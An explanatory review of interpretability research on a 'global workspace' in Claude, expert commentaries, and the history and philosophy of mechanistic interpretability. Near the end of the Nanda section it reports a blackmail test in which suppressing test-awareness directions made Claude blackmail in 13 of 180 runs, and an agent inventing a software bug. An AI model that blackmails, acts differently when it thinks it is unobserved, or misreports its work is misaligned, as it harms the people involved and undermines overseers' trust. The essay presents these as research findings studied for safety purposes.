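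The evidence for broadcasting is more mixed. If many processes use the same representation, swapping it for another should change the answers to many questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that swapping France for China correctly changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across all the countries, months, animals and numbers tested, the swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because Claude's representations of numbers don't match the directions for number words.

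Workspace theory also implies that routine processing should not need the workspace. The team gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. A similar experiment used the number of characters in a line, which Claude has to track to break lines in the right place. The number appeared in the J-space only when a question required it, and changing it there altered Claude's answers but not its line breaks.

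### Removing the J-space

To see what Claude can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the words Claude was about to say, since removing those would have directly interfered with its output.

Claude still wrote fluently and was almost as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the heaviest version. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

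Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that Claude can still do without the J-space as "automatic", but the list doesn't quite match what counts as automatic in people. Claude got worse at answering trivia questions, for instance, although recalling a single fact seems automatic. They suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of automatic processing in a language model. But then automatic tasks would not need the J-space by definition, so this could no longer be a testable prediction of workspace theory. They also say that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

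### Dehaene and Naccache: a landmark with differences

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious. Of the two abilities they look for in a conscious machine, they think Claude clearly has the first, making information globally available, and they find preliminary signs of the second, monitoring itself. For example, when Claude was told not to think about something, "damn" appeared in its J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before its training as an assistant. The Anthropic team warns that the instruction itself, rather than a failure to follow it, may have produced the word.

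The two neuroscientists also proposed experiments, including one that borrows a method for testing conscious control in people. Claude reads a passage that implies France without naming it, then must name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier workspace layers left Claude able to name France, but when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often. Claude seems to need the workspace to deliberately avoid an obvious answer, even when it doesn't need the workspace to give that answer.

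They also asked for evidence of ignition. The Anthropic team replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations jumped from one country's pattern to the other's when the proportions crossed a threshold. This resembles ignition, but the jump appeared in the activations as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space, so it may reflect how the middle layers process any input.

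Dehaene and Naccache list important differences between Claude and people. The brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops, whereas information in Claude passes through the layers once for each word. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and they doubt it has any sense of being the same self over time. Dehaene acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft of their commentary.

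### Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long: a set, a stream or a workspace

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally, think the paper provides strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. Some might help with arithmetic and others with stories, through largely separate mechanisms. The wide influence of the lens directions doesn't rule this out, because the method selects directions that are likely to be influential.

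A workspace in the full sense of the theory would also need separate modules for the stream to connect. The Anthropic team says it has no evidence of clearly separate modules, and without them it is hard to say what broadcasting "globally" would mean.

Even a complete workspace might not be enough for phenomenal consciousness. Scientists developed the theory to explain how conscious states differ from unconscious ones in people, so it need not include anything that both kinds of state share, such as living cells or a body to keep alive. If one of these is necessary for experience, Claude could have a complete workspace and still feel nothing. Butlin and colleagues conclude that the results should modestly raise our estimate of how likely language models are to have experiences, but that great uncertainty remains. They add that access consciousness might matter morally in its own right.

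### Nanda: a working memory, partly replicated

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that the lens reads a kind of working memory. He offers no strong opinion on whether it is a global workspace and considers that the least interesting claim. He had already expected something similar for engineering reasons. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out the steps has to store 7 somewhere, and if many parts of the network need the same concept, storing it in the same direction each time is efficient.

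Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Exchanges weakly shifted what the model reported in the expected direction, and instructing it to think about something worked moderately well. The lens also showed the expected intermediate concepts in tasks involving translation and misspelled words. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says may be because the model is weaker or because his team made mistakes.

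An experiment with two-step questions gave an ambiguous result on Qwen. Swapping the final answer, such as Paris, worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, France. The directions for France and Paris may be so similar that swapping one partly swaps the other, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is good evidence that this explanation doesn't apply to Claude.

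Nanda is also cautious about a new version of the blackmail test. The Anthropic team removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the final Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The intervention may have removed an unwritten suspicion that it was being tested. Or it may only have stopped Claude from writing such words, and not having written "this is a test" could itself change how Claude behaves.

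### A source of tests and a name

Someone expecting only a working memory would have looked for intermediate results such as "spider" and 7. Workspace theory gave researchers a reason to also check whether routine writing survives an exchange, whether ambiguous inputs produce a sudden jump, and whether avoiding an answer needs the workspace more than giving it does.

Gurnee and colleagues also derived a training method from the idea that Claude reasons with representations of things it might say. If so, changing what Claude would say on reflection should change what it does when nobody asks it to reflect. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on the answers. In a test where an agent had invented a software bug, Haiku's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 without any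 prompt to reflect. Removing the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22. Nanda points out that other theories of how language models work could have suggested the same method.

These results would be just as useful if nobody had ever connected the workspace with consciousness, but calling the J-space a global workspace brings in that connection. For Dehaene and Naccache, the name implies that Claude has at least part of what consciousness is. They recognise that someone who is certain that Claude feels nothing could use the same results as a counterexample to their theory. Anthropic states that the experiments do not show that Claude has experiences, but its summary also describes an active J-space pattern as a word being "on its mind".

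Scientists could test the theory in people by comparing brain activity with what their subjects said they had experienced. Claude's reports cannot provide the same test, because the researchers defined the J-space by its influence on what Claude says. Removing J-space contents made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of someone waiting by the phone for bad news.

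## How the ideas travelled: people, venues and critics

Anthropic's researchers cited the theory from which they took the idea of a global workspace, and invited two of the theory's developers to comment. Most of the ideas that interpretability researchers have borrowed are harder to trace, partly because two groups built the field separately, and the newer group often did not know what the older one had published.

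### Two communities and one word

Chris Olah first used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that he wanted to set his study of circuits apart from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not link the phrase to philosophers' earlier work on mechanisms in biology. Kästner and Crook, among others, made that connection later.

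Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the phrase. Whether a study that only trains probes counts as mechanistic depends on which one a speaker has in mind:

| Meaning | What it covers | Does the probing study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No, because a probe alone shows only a correlation |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals | Yes |
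| Narrow cultural | Any work by the community that grew up around the phrase | Only if its authors belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes |

Researchers in natural language processing had looked for grammar inside networks since at least 2016, and from 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. They trained probes, searched for meaningful neurons and sometimes intervened on them. Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned from images to language in 2021. Its work excited newcomers, many of whom feared that AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because their findings might help others build dangerous AI.

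Sorting methods by community led to odd results. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed patching as mechanistic and credited it to Meng and colleagues' paper on editing facts, but classed that paper's editing method as non-mechanistic. Two other teams had already used patching on neural networks in 2020.

When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the older community complained that they were reinventing its methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that Zou and colleagues' work on representation engineering ignored about five years of research on the same topics. Zou and colleagues had read well outside computer science, taking their central contrast from two neuroscientists, but missed this closely related work. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Saphra and Wiegreffe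 think the newcomers' approach was new in research on images, where saliency maps dominated, but continued an existing field in research on language.

Many members of the older community now call their work mechanistic too. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the money, free pizza and jobs that the newer community offers.

### Following the citations

The clearest direct borrowings from philosophy concern causation. Williams and colleagues note that papers on causal abstraction cite philosophers including David Hume, David Lewis and James Woodward. Woodward holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. This is close to a description of an interchange intervention. Links to philosophers are also visible in the disputes over truth probes and introspection. Marks and Tegmark cite the philosophers whose advice they followed, and the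 philosopher Robert Long co-wrote the introspection study that used a second model as the outsider.

Other philosophical ideas reached interpretability research through neuroscience. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) cite Machamer, Darden and Craver on mechanisms but present their own advice as lessons from neuroscience. They complain that many interpretability studies find a component that affects the output without working out what it does. They suspect that this is why the success of edits to a model's stored facts did not depend on where causal tracing had located those facts.

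Their remedy is to work at Marr's three levels, plus a level for the basic operations that make up an algorithm. Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the task is to fill the gap in (France, capital, ?). One possible algorithm gives points to everything associated with France and everything associated with "capital", then picks the answer with the highest total. If Paris and the euro each get 3 points for their association with France, and Paris and Rome each get 2 for "capital", Paris wins with 5. One basic operation that could do this is a lookup in a memory that matches keys to values, and researchers can then check whether particular layers implement such a memory.

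Vilas and colleagues also recommend "severe tests", an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false. The flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained fail this standard, because the mappings found the same algorithm in networks with random weights. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues had already applied Mayo's idea to deep networks in 2023, and Vilas and colleagues cite both Mayo and Bowers. Mayo welcomes Bowers's paper in a 2026 post on her blog, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, as a use of her work in one of the "fields I know very little about".

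People who work in both fields carried ideas between them. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, sort methods for studying brains and networks by Marr's levels. Their team included Wes Gurnee, who had looked for maps inside Llama-2, and the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, had proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial networks. They rarely know whether a method gives the right answer about a brain, but they can check its answer about an artificial network because they can observe and change everything in it. She made the case again with David Bau in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

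Some ideas seem to have been available in neuroscience for years before interpretability researchers used them. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-Paradigmatic*, argues that the field took almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, but was slow to take some of the most useful. Neuroscientists described cells that respond to mixtures of things, a property called "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998. Interpretability researchers began to treat polysemantic neurons as a serious problem only around 2018. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, in 1996.

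A commenter with a background in neuroscience disputed the claim of inheritance. Many of these ideas date from a time when psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers worked closely together, and scientists in every field disable a part to see what changes. The objection is a good one, because methods can be alike without one coming from the other. Sharkey thinks knowing the older work would have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount.

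### Where the two fields meet

Philosophers now also take part in the experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt other researchers' truth probes, and Lederman and Mahowald ran their own injection experiments. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz helped to find the map inside the taxi network. Williams and colleagues list the pair's earlier work as technically informed philosophy.

Conferences have hosted such work. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 44 workshops for 2026 (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). One was *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), in Seoul on 11 July. Its programme included seven-minute slots for Landau and Keren's paper on the concept of representation and for a paper on "monosemanticity" by Kola Ayonrinde, an interpretability researcher, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière. The organisers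 described contact between philosophy and machine learning as "sparse and fragmented".

A separate conference series, PhilML (2026), has brought philosophers and machine learning researchers together since 2021. Its fourth meeting was scheduled for Munich in October 2026. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street of Google helped organise *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a workshop planned for the NeurIPS conference, and the announced speakers included Chalmers.

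AI companies also employ philosophers, though not necessarily to work on interpretability. Amanda Askell, Anthropic's in-house philosopher, wrote most of the document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, *Reify This*, 2026).

### Could researchers do the philosophy themselves?

Williams and colleagues want much more contact between philosophers and interpretability researchers, including philosophers in residence at laboratories, jointly supervised students and reviewers who know philosophy. They expect some researchers to say they can do the philosophy themselves. They answer that doing it well takes training and a knowledge of the literature, and that people who don't have to build the experiments find it easier to question the assumptions behind them.

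In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Jang gives a precedent from biology. The philosopher Lucie Laplane found that scientists used "stemness", the defining property of stem cells, to mean four different kinds of property. Her distinction helped explain why some treatments work for some cancers and not for others. But Jang's main example from interpretability is Sharkey, who noticed that his field could not define "feature", questioned the assumptions it had inherited and proposed an alternative. Sharkey is a scientist, so his example supports the objection at least as well as it supports Jang's argument.

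The evidence that philosophers have already helped is uneven. Williams and colleagues cite the causal abstraction papers and the introspection studies, but call such papers exceptions. A citation is weak evidence of influence, because researchers can add one after designing an experiment. The introspection studies are more convincing because Long had proposed a specific control before he helped run a study that used one.

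In an example from ethics, Williams and colleagues imagine that researchers find three circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and a third sends users who describe chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A method that looks only for concealment might flag all three, although only the first clearly needs removing. Most engineers would see that without help. Williams and colleagues accept that researchers may already draw such distinctions, and claim only that ethics would help them state and defend their reasons. That help would matter more in cases where people disagree.

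Williams and colleagues make a stronger case about the place of behaviour in interpretability. They argue that philosophers of mechanism have always treated behaviour as evidence, because it shows what needs explaining and because two algorithms that give the same right answers may fail in different ways. They are replying to the impression, which some comparisons with psychology can give, that behaviour no longer matters much. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), for example, compares the study of networks' internals to psychologists' move away from behaviourism, the school that studied only outward behaviour.

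### The charge of reification

Weatherby and colleagues accuse interpretability researchers of reifying abstractions, which means treating them as if they were things. They wrote their essay after Pope Leo XIV called for more interpretability research in an encyclical. Olah sat beside the Pope at the encyclical's launch.

They model their argument on Stephen Jay Gould's criticism of intelligence testing. Charles Spearman and others used factor analysis to summarise many test scores with a few numbers, and took the main one to measure a real quantity, general intelligence. Gould objected that the method produces such a number from any data. If two measurements are scaled to vary equally and have a positive correlation of *r*, the best single summary captures (1 + *r*)/2 of their total variation. If the speeds of some boats and the whisker lengths of the ships' cats happened to have a correlation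 of 0.2, the summary would capture 60% of the variation without measuring any real quantity.

Weatherby and colleagues regard a sparse autoencoder as a modern form of factor analysis that produces a dictionary of factors. They also object that researchers let language models label the entries. In one later experiment, the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" had the label "numeric values and related words". They call the Golden Gate Bridge feature cherry-picked.

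The criticism of labels is sound, and Grindrod found a doubtful label even in an example he had chosen for being clean. But a wrong label is a mistake about what a direction represents. The direction may still represent something else or serve an unidentified function in the network.

Researchers can intervene to find out whether a direction is only a statistical artefact. Templeton and colleagues could turn up a feature and see what Claude wrote, an experiment Spearman could not run on a person's general intelligence. Interventions can also mislead, as the false "carried digit" in Llama did, but deleting that variable exposed the error. Lindsay's team exposed another error, according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*. They found neurons in an image network that fired only for particular objects, like the grandmother cells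 of the old joke, but tracing the flow of information showed that these neurons had nothing to do with the network's ability to identify things.

Weatherby and colleagues see little difference between interpretability and the case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe during three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. But tests like these can show researchers that they are wrong. A researcher who deletes a variable may find that it does nothing, whereas ChatGPT kept giving Brooks ideas that fitted his own. The criticism is fairer when researchers name a feature from its most striking examples and never run such a test.

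Some interpretability researchers had made similar criticisms. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* wrote that people should presume most of the useful, strong versions of the linear hypothesis are false until proven. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, has a section on the lack of solid theoretical foundations for methods that break networks into parts.

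Sharkey goes further and suspects that representations may be a "leaky abstraction", a convenient description that fails in places. He and others propose breaking up a network's weights instead of its activations. They look for components that add up exactly to the original weights, **W** = **P**₁ + **P**₂ + … + **P**ₙ, and give the shortest description of how the network works. If **P**₁ stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should change nothing when the input doesn't involve that fact. On this view, a feature is a property of the input that brings a particular component into use. In reply, one researcher rewrote Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and asked what had changed. Others asked what would happen if one large component remained that nobody could explain. Researchers could reify weight components as easily as directions, so the components would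 need the same tests.

Weatherby and colleagues also accuse interpretability of "mistaking a probability distribution for a reasoning soul", and remark that nobody would say a novel creates functional emotions. But Sofroniew and colleagues deny that their results imply experience, and their emotion vectors change what Claude does next, while nothing in a printed novel can do this. The accusation has more force against public statements such as Olah's at the launch of the encyclical, where he spoke of internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", though he added that he didn't know what that meant.

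### From networks back to minds

Researchers have also used results from networks in older debates about the human mind. Fodor argued in 1983 that the mind contains specialised modules, and neuroscientists have long asked whether people are born with a special ability to recognise faces or develop it by seeing many of them. The Transmitter describes a network that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained to identify 450 types of object and name 1,700 celebrities. Disabling certain units impaired its recognition of either faces or objects, but not both, although nobody had designed any part of it for faces. To the researchers' surprise, a network they trained on food also developed units specialised for food. Other teams have since found areas specialised for food in the human brain.

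Dobs's team concluded that the brain must acquire its specialisation for faces from experience. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that a system can acquire one from experience. People might still be born with the specialisation that the network had to learn.

Two of Evelina Fedorenko's students tested how well a language model's activity matched recordings from people's brains. Dropping "the" from the sentences they gave the model hardly affected the match, but changing the nouns and verbs affected it a lot. Fedorenko sees this as partial evidence against the tradition, going back to Chomsky, that puts syntax at the centre of language. The evidence is indirect, since the people whose brains were recorded never saw the altered sentences. Also, even if someone tacitly knows a grammar, a recording of their brain could mostly reflect the meanings of words.

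Experiments on networks have also changed how some philosophers view language models. The workspace study changed the views of Butlin and colleagues, and a further test led Lederman and Mahowald to withdraw their earlier argument for direct access.
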